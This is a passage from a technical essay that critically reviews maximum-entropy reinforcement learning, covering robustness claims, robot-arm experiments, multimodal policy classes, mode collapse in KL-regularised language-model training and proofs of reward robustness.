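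In their introduction, Haarnoja and colleagues say that learning all the ways of performing a task might give an agent a good starting point for fine-tuning, better exploration, and "a more robust behavior in the face of adversarial perturbations". They argue that the agent might be more robust because it has more options for recovering when something disturbs it.

The policy's randomness plausibly explains this. Once an undetected barrier has stopped the puck, a deterministic policy without memory gets the same observation and sends the same command again. A stochastic policy draws a new action at each step, so it may eventually push the puck in another direction, but only if it still gives that direction a reasonable probability in the state where the robot is stuck.

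None of the 2017 experiments tested this. A test would change a trained policy's environment or inputs and measure how well it then performs. The barrier in the maze was there throughout training, so the agent could learn about it. The hallway walls were new to the robot, but it then trained for another 200 rounds among them. In the four-goal task, nobody blocked a goal or a path after training. The experiments measured whether the algorithm covers several modes, explores well and produces reusable policies. An adversary can still easily defeat an agent trained by an algorithm that does all three.

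Two of the experiments also ended with policies that had lost most of the options the argument relies on. The snake only swam forward, and the fine-tuned robot was nearly deterministic. If someone had disturbed these agents after training, the entropy bonus could have helped only through what they had learned during training, for example by making them practise in a wider range of states, rather than by giving them several options when they were disturbed.

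*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a later paper by some of the same authors, cites the 2017 paper for the claim that diverse behaviours improve exploration. For robustness it instead cites Ziebart's 2010 thesis, and that claim is about robustness to errors in the agent's model and estimates.

### A robot arm in 2018

A year later, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) tested soft Q-learning with physical disturbances. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, they used it to train a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with seven joints. They mainly wanted to combine skills, so that a robot that had learned separately to move an object and to avoid an obstacle could do both without learning the combination from scratch.

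Their method averages the soft Q-functions of the two tasks and trains a sampling network on the result. This average is generally not the right soft Q-function for the average of the two rewards, but the error has a limit. With α = 1, each soft Q-function satisfies exp(Qᵢ) = πᵢ exp(Vᵢ), so the soft value of the average is

½(V₁ + V₂) + log ∫ √(π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s)) da.

The logarithm is zero if the two policies are identical and negative otherwise. The averaged Q-function leaves it out, so its values are too high when the policies differ. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the total overestimate is at most the worst-case accumulation of these terms over future states, and they derive a similar limit on how much the combined policy loses.

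Entropy helps here because wider policies overlap more. For two bell-shaped policies whose centres are 1 apart, the term is −0.5 if their standard deviations are 0.5, and −12.5 if they are 0.1. For two different deterministic policies it is minus infinity, so the limit guarantees nothing. Haarnoja and colleagues consider the limit likely to be quite loose.

They tested the method first in simulation, with an arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. One policy learned to push it to a given horizontal position and another to a given vertical position, and the combined policy had to reach the point where both goals are met. The comparison methods were DDPG and normalized advantage functions (NAF), which restricts the Q-function to a single peak in each state. The distances between the cylinder and the target for the combined policies were:

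| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |
| Bottom middle | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom right | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

Each method came closest on one of the three targets. Soft Q-learning was the most consistent, but DDPG did nearly as well even though the guarantee does not cover it. Entropy may make skills easier to combine, but it was not necessary on this task.

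On the real arm, soft Q-learning learned to reach a target position in about ten minutes, considerably faster than DDPG or NAF. Each method was run three times. Soft Q-learning then learned to press one Lego block onto another. The arm first succeeded after half an hour, and training converged after two hours. The final policy succeeded in all 20 test trials.

Haarnoja and colleagues then tested how the policy handled disturbances by forcing the arm into positions far from those it passes through when stacking normally. They report that the arm recovered every time and eventually stacked the blocks. They do not give the number of attempts or the size of the pushes, and they did not push an arm trained with DDPG or NAF in the same way. The test therefore cannot show how much of the recovery came from the entropy bonus, since a policy trained without one might also have recovered.

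The test also covers only one type of disturbance, a push, which changes the current state but leaves the arm and the blocks behaving as they did in training. The experimenters did not search for the positions that would cause the most trouble, as an adversary would. They also explain the recovery differently from the 2017 paper. They believe that the arm recovered because MaxEnt policies explore effectively and diversely. If so, the arm had probably practised in more unusual positions during training. It need not have learned several ways of stacking the blocks, and it is not obvious that several distinct ways existed, since there was only one place to put the block.

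A further experiment on the same arm is closer to the case of the blocked puck. Haarnoja and colleagues put a tower of Lego blocks in the way of the stacking policy, which had been trained without it, and ran the policy ten times. Despite the variety that soft Q-learning gave the policy, the arm hit the tower on every run, though it still stacked the blocks in three. A second policy, trained to avoid the tower while approaching the target, never stacked the blocks. The two policies combined avoided the tower and stacked the blocks in all ten runs, but one of them had been trained with the tower in place.

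## Do later algorithms keep more than one mode?

Some later algorithms do keep more than one mode, at least in tests where several solutions are equally good. An algorithm can lose modes because its policy class cannot represent the softmax target, as when a single bell curve must approximate two peaks. The target may also put nearly all its probability on one mode, in which case even a policy that matches it perfectly will rarely sample the others. Research on robot control has concentrated on the policy class, but in language models the target is usually the bigger problem.

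### Soft actor-critic and the single bell curve

Soft actor-critic (SAC), published in 2018, replaces soft Q-learning's sampling network with a Gaussian policy. For each state, a neural network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent takes the action a = μ + σξ, where ξ is a Gaussian random number. The agent can then sample actions immediately, and a short formula gives the log density used in the entropy bonus.

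Training alternates between a critic and an actor. The critic learns the soft Q-function of the current policy, and it values the next state at

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ], with a drawn from π.

SAC's formula for the value of a state is correct for any policy, whereas the one in soft Q-learning, the logarithm of an integral, is correct only if the agent follows the softmax policy.

The actor then moves the policy towards the softmax target p = exp(Q/α)/Z by minimising the KL divergence from π to p. Multiplied by α, this divergence is

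α KL(π‖p) = E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) ] + α log Z(s).

The last term does not depend on the policy, so SAC can ignore the constant Z, which is hard to compute. It samples an action, evaluates the bracket, and backpropagates through μ + σξ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* that SAC projects the target onto a manageable family of policies, which can give a poor policy when the target has several modes.

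The effect of the projection depends on the direction of the divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, contrasts the two directions term by term. An action that the policy never takes contributes zero to the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), however likely it is under the target. In the forward KL, KL(p‖π), the same action contributes an infinite amount if the target gives it any probability. Dropping a mode is still penalized under the reverse KL, because the policy has to put the missing probability on other actions. If the mode has share w of the target, the total divergence is at least −ln(1 − w) nats, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for one of two equal modes. The paper's conclusion that a policy can collapse to one mode without penalty under the reverse KL is therefore too strong.

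Suppose the target is an even mixture of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 6 apart. A Gaussian that matches one of them has a reverse KL of about 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between them has a standard deviation of about 2.7 and a reverse KL of about 0.84, because it puts too much probability in the gap. SAC therefore does best with a policy that covers one peak. If the centres are only 4 apart, the Gaussian centred between them is better, with a reverse KL of about 0.23. The policy's most likely action is then the midpoint, where the target's density is only 27% of its height at the peaks. The two options are equally good when the centres are about 5.6 apart.

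A higher temperature widens the target's peaks, so the same SAC agent may center its Gaussian policy on one peak at a low temperature and between the two at a higher one. Single Gaussians did this in the one-choice experiment described earlier, moving to the middle at α = 0.26. When the peaks are far apart and unequal, each is a local optimum for the Gaussian, and gradient descent that starts on the lower peak can stay there. Reversing the KL divergence wouldn't help, because the forward-KL fit matches the target's mean and variance, which puts it midway between two equal peaks however far apart they are.

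### Policies that can take other shapes

A policy that replaces the Gaussian has to produce actions quickly and have an entropy that the algorithm can estimate. The entropy of a flexible policy is often hard to estimate. Soft Q-learning avoided estimating it in the policy update by training its sampling network with Stein variational gradient descent, which needs only the gradient of the Q-function.

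Stein soft actor-critic (S²AC), which Messaoud and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the same method more directly. It takes a batch of random actions and moves them, step by step, towards a sample from the softmax of the learned Q-function. This is slow, so S²AC can also train a second network to imitate the result. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, a thousand training steps took 220 seconds with S²AC and 21 seconds with a sampling network trained by their own method. S²AC also needed almost nine times as much graphics memory.

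The diffusion policies in these papers typically take 8 to 20 denoising steps to turn random noise into an action. Many different noise sequences can lead to the same action, so its probability density is an integral over all of them. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2026) avoids this integral by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, whose density is easy to compute. The method adds a bonus at each step that depends on the ratio between this density and that of the opposite step, which adds noise. Maximising reward plus these bonuses minimises a KL divergence between distributions over complete denoising sequences. This divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the corresponding action distributions, so reducing it also limits how far those distributions can differ.

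The upper bound that the algorithm minimises can be very loose. On the circle task, in which two turning directions are equally good, the bound was 288 nats, but the trained diffusion policy was 3.7 nats from the target, measured over whole sequences of actions. It matched the target far better than a Gaussian policy, which was 927 nats away.

FLAME, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, uses flow matching. A flow policy also begins with noise, but a learned velocity field carries the noise smoothly to an action. Training this field normally requires samples from the target, which are not available. FLAME instead takes a point partway along the path, proposes several actions where the path might end, and weights each by exp(Q/α). It then divides the weights by their sum, so the constant Z cancels, as it does in SAC.

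The entropy of a flow policy depends on how much the velocity field compresses or stretches the noise as it turns it into an action. Estimating the entropy in one step is quick but biased. For example, if the flow halves all distances in one dimension, the log density should rise by ln 2, or 0.69, but the one-step estimate is 0.5, so the algorithm overestimates how random the policy is. With five smaller steps, the estimate is about 0.65. One version, FLAME-M, therefore generates each action in one step but uses five to estimate entropy during training. It takes 0.085 milliseconds to produce an action, compared with 0.037 for SAC and 0.25 to 0.88 for the diffusion policies that Li and colleagues timed. The other version, FLAME-R, integrates the standard equations for the density.

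Liu, Teng and Ghaffari (2026), in *MePoly*, kept an explicit formula for the density instead. Their policy is proportional to the exponential of a polynomial in the action, with coefficients that a network computes from the state. A downward-curving polynomial of degree 2 gives a bell curve cut off at the edges of the action range, while degree 4 allows two peaks. With a high enough degree, the policy can approximate any distribution on a bounded range. MePoly computes the normalising constant and the entropy by adding up values on a grid. This works well for two or three action dimensions, but an arm with seven joints would need about 780 billion grid points at 50 per dimension. Liu and colleagues list this scaling as a main limitation.

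### Flexibility without entropy is not enough

Li and colleagues trained FLAME and several other algorithms from scratch on a task with four symmetric goals, much like the one in the soft Q-learning paper. Both full versions of FLAME reached all four goals. SAC reached only one, as did SDAC, a diffusion method that Li and colleagues class as lacking entropy regularisation, and FLAME without its entropy term. Comparing FLAME with and without the term is the most useful test because the policy class stays the same. But the main evidence is a single plot of paths, with no count of runs or of how often each policy reached each goal.

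Results on the circle task followed the same pattern. REPPO, a recent MaxEnt algorithm with a Gaussian policy, collapsed to one turning direction at every heading. DPPO, which trains a diffusion policy for reward alone, also kept a single peak. All three algorithms that Sanokowski and colleagues built by adding their entropy term to diffusion policies assigned probability to both directions, as did TruDi, an earlier diffusion method with an entropy term.

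These results fit the earlier calculation for that task, in which the entropy bonus was the only reason to keep both directions. They also show why an algorithm can lose modes even with a flexible policy and an entropy term. At α = 0.1, dropping a mode that holds 10% of the probability lowers the objective by only about 0.01 per decision. At α = 0.01, if the critic overestimates one of two equal peaks by 0.1, the softmax of its Q-function gives the other peak almost no probability.

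How the algorithm applies the entropy term also matters. DACER, a diffusion method from 2024, controls randomness by adding Gaussian noise to the finished action and adjusting the amount. More noise widens the spread around existing actions, but nothing rewards the diffusion policy itself for keeping a second peak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DACER did not learn to reach several goals, and they think this is most likely because it only scales the noise. *MePoly* also tests a mixture of Gaussians trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Such mixtures can hold several modes, but on two-dimensional navigation tasks they often failed to represent all the valid routes, while MePoly's paths went through different gaps and to different goals. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the approximate gradients that such mixtures typically rely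 on. Here too, the evidence on modes consists of pictures of paths. The paper's robot-manipulation results come from imitating demonstrations, so they don't show how an entropy bonus affects agents trained to maximise reward.

### Rewarding distance instead of entropy

Wang and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a reward for the average log-distance between two actions sampled from the policy, because entropy favours uniform policies rather than multi-modal ones. They can estimate this average from samples alone, so they don't need to compute the policy's density.

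The logarithm stops a policy from scoring well just by placing tight clusters of nearly identical actions far apart. If a policy is uniform over two intervals of width 0.01 whose centres are 10 apart, the average distance between two random draws is about 5. A uniform policy over one interval of width 2 has an average distance of only 0.67. With logarithms, the two clusters score −1.9 and the single interval scores −0.81, because half of all pairs from the two clusters fall in the same cluster, and the logarithms of their very small distances are large negative numbers.

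However, the log-distance bonus has its own bias, because it can create two peaks where the reward has none. If every action in a single interval is equally good, the entropy bonus makes the policy uniform, but the log-distance bonus favours the arcsine distribution, whose density is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. This optimum is known from the theory of electric charges that repel each other on a line. On an interval of width 2, it scores −0.69, better than the uniform policy's −0.81.

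Wang and colleagues built three mazes of increasing difficulty, each with several goals, to test their algorithm, DrAC. A ball starts from a fixed point and earns a reward of 100 for reaching any goal, which ends the attempt. For each algorithm, they first searched for the highest temperature that still gave its best success rate, so that a badly chosen setting would not make its behavior look less varied. They then trained each algorithm with five random seeds. Soft Q-learning and DrAC with a sampling network consistently reached the most goals in all three mazes, and DrAC learned faster. DrAC with a diffusion policy reached fewer goals than soft Q-learning. SAC struggled to reach several goals even at a high temperature.

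Soft Q-learning found about as many goals as DrAC using an ordinary entropy bonus and the same kind of sampling network, which weakens the criticism of entropy. In these mazes, an entropy bonus was enough to keep the modes when the policy class could represent them. DrAC's advantage may come mostly from how it trains the network, by directly following the gradient of the Q-function and the distance bonus.

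Results on other tasks are similar. In a benchmark where the agent generates video game levels, DrAC with a sampling network earned the highest return in both styles of level, and soft Q-learning did badly. Soft Q-learning produced the most varied levels in one of the two styles, but their quality was poor. On six standard locomotion tasks, DrAC with the sampling network beat soft Q-learning on five and had the best result of any method tested on three.

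### How to count modes

Most papers on MaxEnt RL report the average return. As the circle task showed, neither the average return nor the entropy of the visited states can reveal whether a policy has several modes, because different actions may earn the same reward and lead to the same states. The entropy of the actions in one state is more relevant, but it measures the spread of the action distribution rather than its number of peaks.

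Counting the goals an agent reaches works if the designer knows them in advance and every attempt starts in the same place. If the starting positions vary, the count can be misleading. For example, a policy might always push a block clockwise from some positions and anticlockwise from others. It would appear to have two strategies when the attempts are pooled, but it would have only one from any given start, so it would have no alternative if an obstacle blocked its path.

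Sanokowski and colleagues therefore run the agent repeatedly from each starting configuration. For each configuration, they multiply the success rate p by H, the entropy in bits of the split between strategies among successful attempts, then average the products over configurations. With two strategies, pH has a maximum of 1, which the agent reaches by always succeeding and using each strategy half the time. Variety among failed attempts does not raise the score.

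They used this measure on StackCube, a simulated task in which a robot arm may stack two cubes in either order. Over three training seeds, their diffusion policies scored between 0.149 and 0.170 bits when they acted randomly, and the Gaussian policy scored 0.072. A version that generates four actions at a time reached 0.188 bits with a success rate of 88.9%. At that success rate, an even split between the two orders in every configuration would have given 0.889 bits, so even the highest-scoring policy used one order much more often than the other from most starting positions. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the positions of the cubes may make one order quicker, and the softmax target would then also give that order a higher probability.

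In a second task, PushT, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block's initial angle determines whether it is better to turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. The diffusion policy succeeded in 98.3% of attempts overall and the Gaussian policy in 84.5%. Sanokowski and colleagues then varied only the angle. The diffusion policy's preferred direction changed between 190° and 192°, and it succeeded more than 99% of the time at both angles. At 190° it scored 0.467 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 90:10 between the directions. The Gaussian policy solved the task at angles well away from the switch but succeeded in only 1.2% to 1.4% of attempts near it.

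The detailed test near the switch suggests a benefit of several modes that the circle task cannot show, though it used only one training seed. Where the best strategy changes, the target distribution has two peaks. A single bell curve has to jump between them or cover the useless actions in the middle, but a policy that can hold both peaks can shift probability gradually from one to the other.

### When the target has one dominant mode

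Unlike a Gaussian policy, a language model can represent almost any distribution over complete answers, because it samples each word or word fragment from a list. But reinforcement learning often makes its answers less varied, and much of this is due to the target distribution.

Developers usually start from a pretrained model, the reference π_ref, and train a copy of it to earn reward while a penalty keeps it close to the original. For a given prompt, the new model π maximises

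E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a complete answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this penalty equals an entropy bonus plus the average of log π_ref. The objective is therefore MaxEnt RL with temperature β and with β log π_ref(y) added to the reward. The one-choice calculation then gives the optimum directly:

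π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel from their ratio:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

An ordinary entropy bonus corresponds to a reference that gives every answer the same probability, so it splits probability evenly between equally good answers. A pretrained model gives some answers much higher probability than others, and training with the KL penalty preserves the ratios between their probabilities when the answers have equal reward, whatever the value of β.

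Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer A 9% of the time, the equally correct answer B 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The optimal policies for β = 0.1 are:

| Objective | A | B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Reward with reverse KL penalty | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |
| Reward with forward KL penalty | 82% | 9% | 9% |
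| Reverse KL penalty and entropy bonus (α = 0.1), one wrong answer | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| The same, with a million equally likely wrong answers | 4% | 1.5% | 94% |

Under the plain KL penalty, A stays nine times as likely as B. B would need about 0.22 more reward to be as likely as A. If the reference model gave B only a millionth of A's probability, B would need about 1.4 more, which is impossible when a checker only marks answers right or wrong.

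The forward KL penalty, which swaps π and π_ref, has the optimum π = β π_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal reward again keep the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref. This conflicts with the usual reading, as in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that the reverse KL tends to concentrate the policy on one mode while the forward KL tends to spread it over all of them. That reading describes how a restricted policy fits a fixed target, but in training with a KL penalty, the target depends on which penalty is used.

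GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that with weak penalties and equal rewards, which are common in practice, both kinds of penalty tend to specify target distributions that concentrate their probability. When rewards are unequal, a weak penalty concentrates probability even more, because it magnifies small differences in reward, as a low temperature does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula: that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The probability does stay above zero, but an answer that appears once in a million attempts is lost in practice.

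The last two rows of the table show the effect of an entropy bonus. Adding α times the entropy raises the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers to the power β/(α + β), so 9:1 becomes 3:1 when α = β. But the bonus also shifts probability toward wrong answers, which usually far outnumber the right ones. If there are enough wrong answers, nearly all the probability goes to them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at what happens during training instead of at the optimum. They consider a softmax policy over complete answers that follows the exact gradient of expected reward. If p(i) is the probability of answer i and A(i) is its reward minus the current average, the log of the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

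p(i)A(i) − p(j)A(j).

Two correct answers have equal, positive advantages A(i) and A(j) as long as the model still makes mistakes, so the more likely answer pulls further ahead. The ratio of their probabilities grows much more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantage of being correct shrinks as mistakes become rare. Solving their equation for two correct answers and one wrong one gives a ratio that eventually grows no faster than the square root of training time. The policy still collapses onto one answer in the limit, but real training may stop long before then.

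They also claim that collapse occurs regardless of entropy regularisation, but their proof covers only expected reward. Adding an entropy bonus changes the objective, making the softmax policy its unique optimum. Their experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained an agent to move through a grid with four equally good regions, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method common in language-model training that compares each answer's reward with the average of a group. Despite an entropy term, the agent put most of its probability on one region. A weak bonus may well explain this. With a coefficient of 0.01, for example, keeping all four regions instead of one would add only 0.014 to the objective, while the reward in the best regions is more than 2.

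Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group, so that rare successes count for more. The policy should then choose outcomes in proportion to their reward, whatever their initial probabilities, so A and B would end up equally likely. On the grid with four regions, the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a larger grid with sixteen regions, it fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method can reward an outcome only when it appears in a group. If B has a probability of 1% and each group has 16 answers, about 85% of groups will not contain it. GX-Chen and colleagues also propose changing the target instead of adding exploration, and their method, MARA, trains the model towards a target with several modes.

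## Against which changes of reward is the policy protected?

Haarnoja and colleagues only suggested that MaxEnt policies are more robust, but later papers give a short proof for changes of reward. Suppose an agent trains on a reward r, and someone then scores it on a different reward r′. If r′ belongs to a certain robust set, the agent's expected score is at least the value of its MaxEnt objective. The proof also shows which rewards the set contains, and the guarantee doesn't cover many of the mistakes people make when they write a reward function.

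### The proof for a single choice

Suppose the agent chooses once among n actions, and write π·r for its expected reward, Σₐ π(a) r(a). The claim is that

π·r + αH(π) = the minimum of π·r′ over all r′ with α log Σₐ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 0.

To prove it, let q(a) = exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α). The constraint then says that the numbers q(a) add up to at most 1, so q is a probability distribution, possibly with some probability missing. Since r′(a) = r(a) − α log q(a), the expected score is

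π·r′ = π·r + αH(π) + α Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)).

The last sum is the KL divergence from π to q, which cannot be negative when q adds up to at most 1. The score is therefore never below π·r + αH(π), and it equals that value when q = π, which means

r′(a) = r(a) − α log π(a).

With discrete actions, no q(a) can exceed 1, so the worst-case reward r′(a) is never below r(a). The adversary can therefore only raise rewards, which is a strange thing for an adversary to do. The original reward r is not in the set, because leaving every reward unchanged gives q(a) = 1 for all n actions. Under r, the policy earns π·r, which is less than the guaranteed amount unless the policy is deterministic. Eysenbach and Levine called this an important caveat in 2019, and they warned in their 2021 paper that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

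With continuous actions, the policy's probability density can exceed 1, so the worst-case reward can be lower than r. But the set of reward changes the policy is protected against then depends on the units of the action, as differential entropy does.

Subtracting α log n from both sides gives a more useful version. If u is the uniform distribution over the n actions, then αH(π) − α log n = −α KL(π‖u), and the claim becomes

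π·r − α KL(π‖u) = the minimum of π·r′ over all r′ with (1/n) Σₐ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 1.

The left side ranks policies exactly as the MaxEnt objective does, because α log n is the same for all of them. The set now includes r, and the worst case is r′(a) = r(a) − α log(nπ(a)). The adversary lowers the reward of every action the policy takes more than 1/n of the time and raises the reward of every action the policy takes less often.

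The constraint prevents the adversary from lowering any single reward by α log n or more. Because the exponential function is convex, the unweighted average of the rewards over all n actions also cannot fall, so an adversary who lowers the reward of one action must raise the rewards of the others by at least as much in total.

### Two arms

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theorem with two actions, or "arms", that have rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the KL version gives:

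| Policy | Probabilities | Reward on r | Worst-case rewards | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.31 and arbitrarily high | 1.31 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.50 | 2 and 1 | 1.50 |
| Softmax | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.62 and 1.62 | 1.62 |

The greedy policy never takes the second arm, so the adversary can raise that arm's reward without raising the policy's return, and cut the first arm's reward by almost ln 2, or 0.69. The adversary cannot lower the uniform policy's return by changing the rewards. The softmax policy has the highest guaranteed return, 0.31 above the greedy policy's, but it earns 0.27 less than the greedy policy if the rewards do not change.

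The adversary's best response to the softmax policy makes the two arms equally good. Game theorists call this indifference, and it is a standard sign of an equilibrium. If one arm were still better, the agent could raise its worst-case return by choosing that arm more often.

The temperature changes both the set and the guarantee. For the softmax policy on the same two arms:

| α | Probability of the better arm | Limit on the cut to one arm | Guarantee, KL version | Guarantee, entropy version |
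|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 6.93 | 1.51 | 8.44 |

In the entropy version, the robust set shrinks as α rises. Eysenbach and Levine found this somewhat surprising, since it suggests that more entropy makes a policy less robust. The last column shows why this happens. At α = 10, every reward in the set raises at least one arm's reward by 6.93 or more, so a guarantee of 8.44 is little evidence of robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that in the KL version the set grows with the temperature, as expected. A higher temperature therefore protects the agent against more rewards, but with a lower guarantee on each of them.

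### Many steps

In a longer task, the adversary chooses a reward r′(s, a) for every state and action, and the constraint applies separately in each state. The one-choice inequality then holds in every state, and summing it over the states the policy visits gives the same result for the whole return. The proof keeps the dynamics fixed, and extending it to changed dynamics takes further assumptions.

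For the optimal policy, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case change in reward equals the action's advantage, which is its soft Q-value minus the state's soft value. In their example, an agent in a grid earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The agent then has no reason to prefer any direction.

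In their 2021 theorem, Eysenbach and Levine use a robust set that depends on the policy. Instead of limiting the adversary in every state, they limit the average over the states that the policy visits:

E[ Σₜ log ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a′) − r′(sₜ, a′)) da′ ] ≤ ε, with α = 1.

The adversary can therefore exceed the limit in one state by staying below it in another. If the policy visits two rooms once each, the adversary can take 5 from every reward in the first room and add 5 to every reward in the second. It could not make that change against a policy that visited only the first room. When two policies have different worst-case returns, part of the difference may come from which reward changes are allowed against each policy. With a limit in every state, the adversary has the same options against every policy, and only the worst option depends on the policy.

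The worst-case return equals the MaxEnt objective at ε = 0, not at some positive ε as stated in the theorem. For any ε above 0, the adversary can also lower all the rewards by a constant until the average reaches the limit, which reduces the return by exactly ε. This does not affect which policy maximises the MaxEnt objective, as long as ε is the same for all policies.

### How the result developed

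The core of the proof is older than deep reinforcement learning and is about prediction. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), as Eysenbach and Levine restate them, showed that

max over p of H(p) = max over p of [ min over q of E[−log q(x)] ], with x drawn from p.

Here q is a forecast of x, and −log q(x) is the forecaster's loss. The best forecast is q = p, with an expected loss of H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy is the hardest to forecast. This result does not involve rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014) brought it closer to reinforcement learning by treating a single decision with a KL penalty as a game against an adversary who alters the payoffs. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Ortega and Lee also found the indifference condition.

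In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to multi-step tasks and described the set of rewards corresponding to Shannon entropy. Their adversary in effect chooses the forecast q for every state and adds −log q(a|s) to the reward, so the addition is larger for actions that q makes less likely. The agent maximizes its worst-case reward by balancing good rewards against being hard to predict.

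Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, showed that entropy is only one case. A regulariser is any term that training adds to the reward objective to favour some policies over others. Their theorem covers every objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Instead of a hard limit, their adversary pays a price for changing the reward, and the regulariser determines that price. For SAC the price is

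α × max over s of [ (1/n) Σₐ exp((r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/α) − 1 ].

Husain and colleagues describe this as a high penalty for moving far from the original reward. That is true only when the adversary cuts rewards, because raising a reward lowers the penalty. The adversary changes with the regulariser. For example, if an agent learns by imitating an expert, with a KL penalty for differing from the expert's behaviour, the adversary is penalised for setting low rewards in the states and actions that the expert favours.

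The choice of regulariser therefore determines the adversary, meaning the set of reward changes the policy is protected against. Someone who adds an entropy bonus to improve exploration also gets this protection, but the derivation doesn't show that the set includes the reward errors likely in their task.

Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward even without the regulariser. They find this striking because it connects regularised policies to utility theory. We learn little from this about the entropy bonus, however, because every policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, including one that always takes the worst action under the original reward. They show that the worst-case reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], and their proof shows that all policies earn the same total on a reward of this form.

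Brekelmans and colleagues brought these results together, derived the robust set and worst-case reward for KL penalties and a wider family of divergences, and explained why the entropy and KL versions differ. They also allow a reference policy π_ref that is not uniform. The constraint then becomes Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp((r − r′)/α) ≤ 1, so the adversary can make larger cuts to the reward for actions that the reference rarely takes. This form applies to language models trained with a KL penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 90%, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the worst-case reward for that answer is lower than the original reward by 0.1 × ln 90, or 0.45.

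### Starting from the adversary

According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction in *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization*, starting with a robust set and deriving the regulariser that matches it. This order is more natural for a designer who knows what might go wrong, and simple examples show that the matching regulariser is often not entropy.

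If each reward may be too high by up to 0.5, independently of the others, the adversary lowers all of them by 0.5, and every policy loses exactly 0.5. In the two-armed example, the greedy policy has the highest worst-case expected reward, 1.5, compared with 1.23 for the softmax policy. The agent gains nothing by randomising, because the adversary can lower the rewards of all actions at once.

Now suppose the adversary can move the pair of rewards by a Euclidean distance of at most d, so that a larger change to one arm leaves less for the other. The worst-case expected reward is π·r − d‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their probability, which an entropy bonus also encourages. But the greedy policy is still best for d up to 1, the gap between the two arms' rewards. At d = 2, the best policy takes the better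 arm 69% of the time.

Eysenbach and Levine also ask whether MaxEnt RL can produce the best defence against a set of reward changes that someone else has chosen. In a trivial sense it always can, because an agent trained on the reward log π*(a|s) at α = 1 learns π*, where π* is the best defence. But computing this reward requires π*, so the robust problem has to be solved first.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest a more practical approximation. The designer looks for training rewards whose robust sets contain all the rewards of concern, then picks the one with the highest MaxEnt objective. They tried this at α = 1 on ten small problems with five actions and five possible rewards. On average, the method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case return, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random.

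In the blocked-puck example, the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the temperature α. The possible rewards for going left and right are (0, 9) if the barrier is on the left and (10, 0) if it is on the right. The most robust policy goes left 47.4% of the time and has a worst-case return of 4.74. At α = 1, the approximation yields a policy that goes left half the time, with a guaranteed return of only 0.69, although the policy's true worst-case return is 4.5. At α = 100, the policy goes left 47.5% of the time and the guaranteed return is 4.62. The training reward at this temperature is about 10 higher for the right route, whereas the original return is 1 higher for the left.

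### Rewards outside the set

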